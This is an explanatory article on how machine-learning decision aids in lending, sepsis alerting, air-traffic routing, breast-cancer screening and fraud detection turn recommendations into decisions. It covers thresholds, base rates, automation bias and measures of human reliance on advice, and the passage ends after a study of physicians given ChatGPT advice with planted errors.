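# Machine-learning decision aids in finance, healthcare and transport: when a recommendation becomes a decision

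## What a decision aid is, and the steps from a model's output to an act

A decision aid is a system whose output is meant to inform the person formally responsible for a decision. Banks use them to judge loan applications, hospitals to spot patients who are getting worse, insurers to rule on claims, and transport operators to plan around traffic. Many now use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in records of past cases instead of following rules written by people. The organisation that runs the system will normally say that a person decides, but whether that is true depends on what happens between the output and the act.

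Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Software uses her application and credit history to estimate a 22 percent chance that she will default (fail to repay). The bank's policy is to mark any application above 20 percent for refusal. A loan officer sees the word "refuse" beside her name, looks through the file and confirms the refusal.

In a hospital ward, software might estimate several times an hour how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When an estimate passes a level the hospital chose, an alert appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse goes to the bedside, calls a doctor or dismisses the alert.

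The third case is a planning tool called SMART. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using it in September 2026 for flights at three Washington-area airports. It uses 200 data streams to forecast where traffic could exceed capacity and to find flights that could take another route. Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a national command center in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace. Managers there decide whether to act.

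### The chain, and who chooses at each step

All of these cases run along the same chain.

| Step | Loan | Hospital alert | Flight routes | Who mostly chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Application, credit history | Pulse, temperature, blood tests | Weather, flight paths, traffic, staffing | Developer |
| Score | Chance of default | Chance of sepsis | Forecast of demand against capacity | Developer |
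| Threshold | 20 percent | The hospital's alert level | The overload that prompts a proposal | Manager |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Check this patient | Take another route | Developer and manager |
| Response | Confirm or override | Go, call or dismiss | Accept or pass | Front-line user |
| Act | A refusal letter goes out | Treatment starts, or does not | The flight changes route | Front-line user, or software |
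| Outcome | She borrows elsewhere or goes without | The patient recovers or worsens | The flight saves time or does not | Nobody directly |

Here, a score is a number that a model assigns to a case, and a threshold is the score at which the treatment of a case changes. An override is an act that departs from the recommendation.

The front-line user becomes involved late in the process. Before a loan officer opens a file, a developer has decided what counts as a default and which facts about the applicant the model may use. A manager has set the threshold and working rules that are not in the software, such as how many files an officer must close in a day and whether an override needs a written reason. The officer may know little about these decisions. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that a company called Air Space Intelligence built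 the SMART software, and that the controllers' union said it had taken no part in the system's design, testing or introduction.

The "person" in the chain can also be several people. A SMART proposal passes through two offices before a local manager sees it. Those offices may already have filtered out the bad proposals, but the manager may also hesitate to reject a proposal that colleagues have endorsed twice.

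### Where a score comes from

Most scores come from supervised learning. A developer who builds a loan score starts with old loans whose ending the bank already knows. Each one has inputs (income, debts, missed payments) and a label, 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. The model is a formula with adjustable weights. In logistic regression, a simple and long-established method, the formula is

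p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the inputs, the b's are the weights and p is the estimated probability of default. Say the weights are −3 as a base, 0.8 for each missed payment and 2 for the share of income that goes on debt. A borrower with two missed payments who spends 40 percent of her income on debt gets z = −3 + 1.6 + 0.8 = −0.6, and so p is about 0.35.

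Training compares that estimate with what happened. If she repaid, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), about 0.44. If she defaulted, it is −ln(p), about 1.04, which is larger because the model gave default a lower probability than repayment. The training program adjusts the weights to make the total penalty over all the old loans as small as it can, and the developer then checks the result on loans not used in training. Neural networks and other large models use a far more complicated formula but are trained in much the same way.

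If a credit model is well calibrated, a score of 0.35 means roughly that 35 of every hundred past borrowers similar to the applicant defaulted. The bank decides whether that risk is too high when it sets its threshold for approval, so a bank willing to take more risk could approve an applicant whom another bank would reject on the same score. Developers also use judgement in defining default, the label the model is trained to predict. One developer may count a borrower as in default after three months of arrears and another after six, and their models will then give the same applicant different scores.

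A language model that writes advice gets to its output by another path. Its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and then refines it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this later stage post-training, and they describe general-purpose systems that firms frequently adapt to particular fields. Give such a model the loan file and it may return a paragraph that recommends refusal, with reasons. Unless someone has also trained it on loans with known endings, nobody has fitted that paragraph to a record of who repaid. It comes with no error rate until the bank measures one, and a second run on the same file may produce different advice. The chain also loses a visible joint. The model goes from data to recommendation in one move, with no number in between on which a manager could set a threshold.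 (A manager can ask the model for a number, but a number that it writes out on request is not automatically an estimate of the kind described above.)

### Levels of automation

Engineers worked on the division of labour between people and computers long before machine learning reached the loan desk. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were dealing with people who steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and who have to hand some of the work to a computer on the vehicle. The scale of ten levels that grew out of their report is still the usual starting point. In paraphrase:

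1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It proposes one.
5. It carries out that one if the person approves.
6. It carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only when its own program calls for a report.
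10. It acts on its own and leaves the person out.

The bank is at level 5 if the officer's click sends the letter. The local manager who receives a SMART proposal is at about level 4. The hospital alert is harder to place because it may only flag a patient without naming a treatment, and the scale is mostly about choosing and acting.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The hospital alert has high automation for acquisition and analysis, low automation for selection, and none for action. SMART is similar but has somewhat more automation for selection, because it also proposes routes. The loan system is highly automated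 in nearly every function, with one manual checkpoint before the letter goes out.

This is a better description than a single number because it shows how much automation can come before a person who appears to be in charge. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. By that definition, much of SMART's forecasting is automation, no matter who approves the route. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A loan officer who once assessed applicants now checks assessments, which may be harder to do well.

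Writers on policy tend to use broader terms. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) distinguish a human "in command", who holds ultimate authority over the system, from a human "in the loop", who takes part in its decisions, and a human "on the loop", who monitors a mostly autonomous system and intervenes when something goes wrong. Like the ten levels, these terms describe the role a person is designed to have, but they don't specify what the person does in that role when busy. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that the person may have little room to override the system in practice.

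### How a human can decide and the outcome still not be theirs

The officer confirmed the refusal of the woman with a score of 22 percent, so a human took the last step. But if the officer would have confirmed an approval just as readily had her score been 19 percent, with everything else in her file the same, then the score and the threshold settled the outcome and the officer's signature made no difference.

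Something similar can happen even when the person does not defer to the software. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of software that screens images of the retina for eye damage from diabetes, and they recommend that a physician review its findings to avoid false positives. A careful physician will catch those, but if only the flagged images reach her, she will never see a patient whom the software wrongly passed as healthy. Similarly, a planner choosing between two proposed routes cannot pick a better one that was dropped earlier.

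The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that it is a common mistake to believe human supervision rules out automated decision-making. The person receives the product of a series of automated steps, and if they accept it mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves is called automation bias, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for the whole process. The EDPS does not class every recommendation system as an automated decision-maker, but it advises organisations to presume automation where people rely heavily on recommendations, and to build their oversight accordingly.

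That seems right as a precaution, but it leaves open how anyone would know that people are leaning heavily.

### Influence of advice

Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's act matches the recommendation. It can be a badly misleading measure, although it is the obvious one to use and is easy to calculate from the logs.

Two hypothetical loan officers each handle the same 100 files. The system recommends refusal in 30 of them, and both officers refuse exactly those 30, so each agrees with the system 100 percent of the time. One officer read every file and reached the same answers on her own, while the other copied the recommendations. To tell them apart, one has to ask what each would have done if the system had given the opposite advice on the same files. The officer who read the files would still have refused the same 30, whereas her colleague would have approved them.

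The influence of advice is the size of that difference: how much the probability of an act changes when only the advice changes and the case stays the same. For a refusal in case x,

influence(x) = P(refuse | x, advice "refuse") − P(refuse | x, advice "approve").

It is 0 for the officer who judged each file alone and 1 for the officer who copied.

Low agreement can also mislead. An officer might refuse 10 percent of a set of borderline applications when the screen shows "approve" and 40 percent of the same set when it shows "refuse". She rejects most of the advice to refuse, which a manager could cite as proof of independent judgement. But changing the advice from "approve" to "refuse" still raises her refusal rate by 30 percentage points, and three in four of the refusals she gives when advised to refuse would not have happened if the screen had shown "approve".

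The definition refers only to acts, so it also covers arrangements with no person in them. If software automatically refuses everyone above 20 percent, the influence of its output is 1. Influence does not imply a mistake, since following advice that is better than the officer's own judgement improves results, and a bank that pays for a decision aid with no influence has wasted its money. Influence is worrying when it stays close to 1 in cases where something in the file should have stopped the officer from following the advice.

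The influence of advice on a decision is hard to measure, because nobody can show the same officer the same file twice, with opposite advice, and have her come to it fresh both times. Researchers instead vary the advice at random across people or cases and compare averages. Organisations seldom do that with live decisions, so public argument often relies on weaker evidence. The EDPS's example is HART, a tool that Durham police in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. That may well be right, but officers would also have agreed with the tool frequently if they had reached the same conclusions on their own from the same criminal records. The FAA's early figures for SMART have a similar gap. Pope reports that the tool had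 helped to reroute 180 flights by November 2026, when the agency announced its extension to the airspace of all 22 en route centers. That figure counts only acts, so even calculating an agreement rate would require the number of proposals that managers turned down. Measuring the tool's influence would require knowing which of the 180 flights they would have rerouted anyway.

### Four routes from advice to decision

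In finance, healthcare and transport, a recommendation usually becomes a decision in one of four ways. First, a fixed rule may act on the score, for example by sending a refusal when the score is above a cutoff, or by keeping a file from reaching a person when the score is below one. Second, and less visibly, workload and targets can make it hard to disagree with the model. An employee who must close a case every few minutes, or whose manager tracks departures from the model's prediction, has the power to disagree but little chance to use it. Third, in a cockpit or a moving car, the event may be over before anyone has time to weigh the advice. Fourth, whoever controls which options people see can influence the decision while leaving them free to choose among those options. For example, a planner comparing two routes may never learn that there was a third.

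## Thresholds and routing: which cases are flagged, and which no person examines

Somebody has to choose a cutoff for any rule that acts on a score. The choice depends mostly on which mistakes the organisation would rather make, though it can look like a technical one.

### Setting a threshold from costs

A lender's model predicts defaults, so a "positive" is a predicted default. Refusing a person who would have repaid is a false positive, and lending to a person who then defaults is a false negative, or miss. C_fp and C_fn are the costs of these mistakes.

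If an applicant's chance of default is p, refusing her costs the bank (1 − p) × C_fp on average, because the refusal is a mistake only if she would have repaid. Approving her costs p × C_fn. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

and collecting the p's on one side gives

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Suppose a default costs a bank 6,000 and refusing a good borrower costs it 500 in lost interest. To minimize its expected losses, the bank would refuse applicants whose probability of default is above 500 / 6,500, or 7.7 percent. But refused applicants may also take their savings and future mortgages elsewhere. If the bank therefore raises its estimate of the cost of a wrongful refusal to 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,000 / 7,000, or 14.3 percent.

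Suppose an applicant has an estimated 10 percent risk of default. Under the old costs, refusing her costs the bank 450 on average and approving her costs 600, so the screen shows "refuse". Under the new costs, refusing her costs 900 and approving her still costs 600, so the screen shows "approve", although the model and her file are unchanged. The person who set the cost of losing a customer therefore decided her case, probably months before she applied.

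The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of costs that a threshold implies. The bank that refused a woman at 22 percent had its threshold at 20 percent, which makes sense only if a default costs the bank four times as much as a wrongful refusal. Its managers have chosen that ratio even if they never wrote down either figure. Both figures cover only the bank's own costs. Unless someone adds it, the formula leaves out the harm to the applicant, who may have needed the loan for a car to get to work.

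Some thresholds are set by rank. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that offered places to women whose mammogram (breast X-ray) looked clear but whose AI score was in the top 6.9 percent. A cutoff by rank is attractive when the next step is scarce, as MRI scans are. But it doesn't fix a level of risk, so the same woman could fall inside the top 6.9 percent in one town and outside it in another, depending on who else came for screening.

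### Base rates and alert fatigue

A threshold that makes sense for each individual patient can still produce too many alarms across a ward. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are ill. Software with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 16 of the 20 ill patients. If its specificity is 90 percent, it correctly leaves 882 of the 980 well patients unflagged but flags the other 98.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
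|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alerts, 16 are true, a positive predictive value of 14 percent. The value is low because the well outnumber the ill by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the well produces more alerts than a high success rate among the ill. If 4 percent of the patients were ill, the same software would produce 128 alerts, of which 32, or 25 percent, would be true. A vendor who tests a product on very sick patients can therefore report a much better figure than an ordinary ward will get.

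Someone who answers all 114 alerts and finds 98 healthy patients learns, correctly, that most alerts are false. Alert fatigue is the drop in attention that follows. A nurse who dismissed every alert from her desk would be right 86 percent of the time, so it's hard to call any single dismissal careless, but she would miss all 16 patients the software had correctly flagged.

The cost formula leaves out alarm fatigue. It counts every false alarm as the same loss, say ten minutes of a nurse's time, even though each one also makes her a little less likely to respond to the next. A hospital that took fatigue into account would give false alarms more weight and so set a higher threshold. It would then flag fewer of the patients who are ill, in the hope that staff would respond properly to the remaining alerts.

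### The Epic sepsis model, then and now

The best-known case of this problem is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic patient records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An outside team tested it in 2021 and found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) still uses the 2021 result as its main example of a deployed model that discriminated poorly.

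Later tests of that version supported the outsiders' findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies totalling 922,754 patients or hospital visits and got 0.65. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) concluded that alerts fired at random would have had similar specificity. One suspected fault was that the model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already spotted the infection.

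Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that each hospital can retrain on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The 2021 result therefore no longer fairly describes what Epic sells, but it may still describe what some hospitals use. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were on the old version, compared with 95 (with 731 hospitals) on the new one.

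The upgraded software still has the base-rate problem. Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, and at that setting only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on three hospitals around Boston, reports results very close to the worked example. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of hospital stays, and the model's sensitivity was 62 percent and its specificity 87.6 percent. Of the flagged patients, 14.5 percent had sepsis, or about six false alarms for each true one.

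Even that figure makes the alerts look more accurate than they are, because it counts each patient once, while the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues judged scores throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and counted 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues, using a 12-hour window, estimated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case.

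Wong and colleagues recommend muting the software for a while after each alert, having calculated that eight hours of silence would substantially cut the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight hours and saw the area under the curve fall from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They explain that an early false alarm silences the alert that would have come shortly before the patient fell ill. The two findings can both be true, since Wong and colleagues counted alerts, while Tuttle and colleagues measured how well scores still separated patients who fell ill from those who did not. The exact drop may not apply elsewhere, because it comes from one hospital group that had not retrained the model on its own patients, but the mechanism is plausible enough that a hospital should check for it before muting alerts.

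Thresholds also don't transfer well between hospitals. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk, so a hospital can't put the score directly into the cost formula. They also tested the model against three official definitions of sepsis on 198,494 hospital visits. The share of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 percent, and the area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94, so a hospital can make the model look better or worse by changing its definition of sepsis.

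Some patients never get a usable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. They made up 9.8 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1 percent at Michigan. On a ward a nurse will still see these patients, with or without an alert. (Whether the alerts save lives is another matter, which Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure.)

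### Two thresholds: clear, review, act

In a hospital, a nurse may notice a patient whom the software did not flag, but in an office there may be no one to notice an unflagged case. Many organisations use two thresholds. Software clears cases that score below the lower one, acts on those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. Under this routing, the score determines which cases a person examines and how closely.

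The cost argument extends to this arrangement. Let a review cost r, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. Clearing a case costs p × C_fn on average, acting on it costs (1 − p) × C_fp, and reviewing it costs r. Review is then the cheapest of the three when

r / C_fn < p < 1 − r / C_fp.

With the original loan costs of 6,000 and 500, and a review that costs 60, a person should review every application with a default risk between 1 and 88 percent. If a review costs 300, the range shrinks to between 5 and 40 percent. At about 460, the two thresholds meet at 7.7 percent, the earlier single threshold, and no applications go to an officer.

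The cost of an employee's time therefore helps determine who gets a human decision. A reviewer who makes mistakes is worth less than a perfect one, which further narrows the band of cases worth sending to review. Outside that band the software decides alone, even if the organisation says that people make the decisions.

Errors in the outer bands are also hard to detect. A bank learns which approved borrowers default, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. An organisation may clear cases automatically because it considers this harmless, as insurers do when software approves treatment requests. Wrongly cleared cases will then go unnoticed unless someone reviews a random sample.

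### MASAI: one radiologist or two

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with a commercial program, Transpara. In the Transpara group, the program's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's images. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full trial population.

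Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also flagged roughly the top 1 percent of examinations, and radiologists were told to call those women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Sixteen radiologists took part, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

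The AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2 percent fewer than the other group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other (5.0 per 1,000). False positives were nearly equal, at 772 and 765 respectively.

A rule that removes a reader could let some cancers through even if screening finds more overall, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which screening did not find and which doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a final count of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI support would produce at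 most 20 percent more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 18 percent more, is just within that limit.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers (82 against 93), but a difference of 11 cases among some 106,000 women could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the trial removed nearly half of the readings without a substantial rise in missed cancers, which is still impressive.

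Sensitivity also rose, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, with specificity unchanged at 98.5 percent. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers, and most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found. If some of those would never have caused harm, finding them raised sensitivity without helping the women who had them. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

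In MASAI, at least one radiologist looked at every woman's images, so the software never made the final decision alone. The interim results show how strong the pressure to rely more on the software could become. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) groups the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group by score.

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
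|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, finding one cancer in the lowest band would take about 100 hours. A health service short of radiologists might decide that those hours would do more good elsewhere, and it may be right. But then no person would read the examinations of three quarters of the women, and the six with cancer would receive a clear result. MASAI did not test leaving the lowest band unread, so its safety results don't cover that practice.

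In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, software reading alone detected 246 of 269 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists. The study's routing worked in the opposite direction to MASAI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination above a set score went to a consensus meeting even when no radiologist had picked it out, so the software could add human attention to a case but not remove it. A mistaken high score under that rule takes up a few minutes of a meeting, whereas a mistaken low score in MASAI means the woman's examination gets no second reader.

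It is hard to tell how much the radiologists in MASAI deferred to the score. They could see it while they read because Lång and colleagues wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring ones should help them miss fewer cancers. But this knowledge could also lead a tired radiologist to skim the low-scoring mammograms. The radiologists clearly did not follow the software blindly, since they recalled only 38.9 percent of the women with the special flag, despite an instruction to recall all but the obvious false positives. The trial compared the whole package (routing, visible scores and marks on suspicious areas) with double reading, so it can't separate the effects of the individual parts.

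A software update can also change which cases are flagged, even if the written rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares an older and a newer version of a commercial model, and finds that the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1 to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, that update would send more women with cancer to two readers, and an update that lowered this share would send fewer.

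### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks have much less time than radiologists, because they have to answer a card payment while the customer stands at the till. So a model scores the payment, and software approves it, asks the customer for extra confirmation, or blocks it. Usually no employee examines a blocked payment until the customer calls to complain.

For example, a bank might handle a million payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent. If its model caught 80 percent of the frauds and had a specificity of 99.8 percent, far better than any of the sepsis figures, it would still produce about 2,400 alerts a day, of which 400 would be true. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take 50 people a full working day, and the last customers in the queue would wait all day for their payments to go through.

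The cost formula can give harsh results here. Suppose the bank bears the whole loss from a fraud and sets the cost of a wrongful block at 5, for a phone call and some annoyance. The software would then block a payment of 50 when the chance of fraud reached 5 / 55, or 9 percent. For a payment of 5,000 the threshold would be 0.1 percent, so the software would block a payment that was 99.8 percent likely to be genuine. But a large payment may be the deposit on a flat, which the buyer may lose if the money arrives late. If the bank put that harm at 1,000, the threshold would rise to 16.7 percent. As with the refused loan, the formula includes the customer's loss only if somebody at the bank decides that it should.

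Money-laundering checks leave more to human judgment. The bank's software looks for suspicious patterns over weeks or months, such as many small cash deposits followed by a transfer abroad, and sends an alert to an analyst. She either closes it or passes it on, in which case the bank may report the customer to the authorities. Because launderers are a tiny fraction of customers, she spends most of her day reviewing innocent people.

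A bank can respond by adding a model that scores the alerts and closes the weakest ones automatically. This saves a great deal of work, but the model needs reliable labels to learn from. Fraud models get fairly reliable ones because customers complain when money disappears. Missed money laundering doesn't prompt such complaints, and the authorities may never tell the bank what became of a report, so the obvious labels left are the analysts' own past decisions. If analysts used to close a certain kind of alert too quickly, the new model will learn to close it too, and no analyst will see those alerts to find the mistake.

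### What the person sees

Somebody still has to decide how to show the output for the cases that do reach a person. The same woman with the 22 percent chance of default could appear on the loan officer's screen in at least five ways.

| Form of display | What the officer sees | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "22 percent" | What the bank counts as too risky |
| Colour band | A red mark | Whether she is at 21 percent or 60 |
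| Ranked list | 38th riskiest of today's 400 applicants | Her actual risk |
| Single option | "Refuse" | The score, and how near the line she is |
| Pre-filled default | A refusal letter, ready to send | That there is still a choice to make |

A bare score leaves the most judgment to the officer, who has to decide what 22 percent means for a loan of this size. Two officers may therefore draw the line in different places and treat similar applicants differently. A colour band sets the same line for every officer, but it makes an applicant at 19 percent look very different from one at 21 percent, even though the model's estimates for them are nearly the same.

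A ranked list has no official threshold, but the number of cases staff can read in a day sets one in practice. An investigator who can get through 40 files starts at the top and leaves the 41st unread. When a colleague is off sick, the cutoff moves up the list, though no manager has decided that the cases now below it are safe to ignore.

An officer shown a single option has to open the file to find out whether the case was close, and if that option is pre-filled, she also has to undo it to decide otherwise. Both designs can be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer carries out its proposal if the person approves, but the officer's task differs. If she has to type "refuse", she must at least form the decision first, whereas she can send a finished refusal letter with one click. To approve instead, she would have to delete the letter, choose a reason from a menu and perhaps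 explain herself to a manager.

Designers can also control the order in which information appears. In MASAI, Transpara marked suspicious areas on the images, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were to read the whole case before switching them on. However, the overall score was already in the worklist when they opened the case.

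## How people respond to advice, and whether the pair does better

A person can over-rely on a decision aid by accepting advice that is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting advice that is right. Organisations usually defend these aids by saying that a person and a system together do better than either alone. That is true only if the person avoids both mistakes often enough, and in many experiments people don't.

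### Automation bias and attention

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A loan officer who refuses a good applicant because the screen shows "refuse" makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. A nurse who walks past a sick patient because no alert has appeared makes an omission error, which means missing a problem the software did not flag. Omission errors are harder to notice because the nurse has no advice to question.

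In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute such errors to how people divide their attention, rather than to laziness or blind faith in computers. People at work usually have several things to do at once. Checking a system that is nearly always right takes effort and rarely finds a problem, so they shift their attention to tasks where it seems more useful. Each day without a problem gives them another reason to check less, and when the system does fail, they are busy with something else.

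On this account, automation bias is a by-product of a fairly sensible way to divide one's time. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't reliably prevent it. Some people in the experiments they reviewed followed the system's advice even after opening readings that contradicted it. They seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A log showing that a loan officer had a file open for three minutes is therefore weak evidence that she weighed what was in it.

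Attention is probably only part of the explanation. Romeo and Conti (2025), who reviewed 35 studies from the previous ten years in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also stress how hard the advice is to check. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with a reference table in seconds, but checking a risk estimate built from hundreds of inputs would mean redoing much of the assessment. They add that people trust a more accurate system more and then examine its output less critically. After an upgrade, the system may therefore make fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them.

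### Two measures of reliance

To find out whether people rely on advice too much or too little, researchers often ask them to decide a case on their own, then show them the advice and let them decide again. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe a scoring method that Schemmer and colleagues developed for such experiments. It leaves out every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because agreement does not prove reliance. The cases of disagreement give two measures:

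- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps to her answer against wrong advice.

An ideal user would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and these scores are reversed for someone who always ignores it.

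Suppose a loan officer reviews old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. In 40 of them her first answer is wrong and the system's advice is right, and she switches in 30, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. In another 20 she is right and the advice is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 12, so her relative self-reliance is 0.60. Switching to the advice corrected 30 of her decisions and made 8 wrong, a net gain of 22 correct decisions.

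Now give her a worse system, so that she is right and the advice is wrong in 60 cases instead of 20. With the same habits she keeps her answer in 36 of those cases and gives it up in 24, and her net gain falls to 6. If *a* is the number of cases in which the advice could correct her and *b* the number in which it could mislead her, the gain over deciding alone is

gain = (relative AI reliance × a) − ((1 − relative self-reliance) × b).

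With her habits and 40 cases to correct, the gain disappears when *b* reaches 75. To tell whether a tool will help its staff, a bank needs to know how often the tool is wrong in cases the staff would have got right, as well as the two measures.

In practice, a person who uses a decision aid would probably change her habits. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the public to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of two models, one of which was trained on far too many dengue cases. That model made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the advice.

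Most of this research has involved people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance in this stricter way, and 20 of them used novices. Most of the 22 studies also asked participants to decide before seeing the advice. A loan officer who sees "refuse" from the start doesn't first reach her own decision, so she may rely on the advice more than people in these experiments do.

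### Physicians and planted errors

Researchers can also measure over-reliance by planting mistakes in the advice given to only some of the participants. Qazi and colleagues (2025) did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. The recommendations were error-free for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

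| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The group averages are raw scores. The differences in the last column include the researchers' statistical adjustment, so they are larger than the gaps between the averages. The diagnosis scores differ slightly from the share of correct diagnoses because the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, allows half marks for a partly correct answer.

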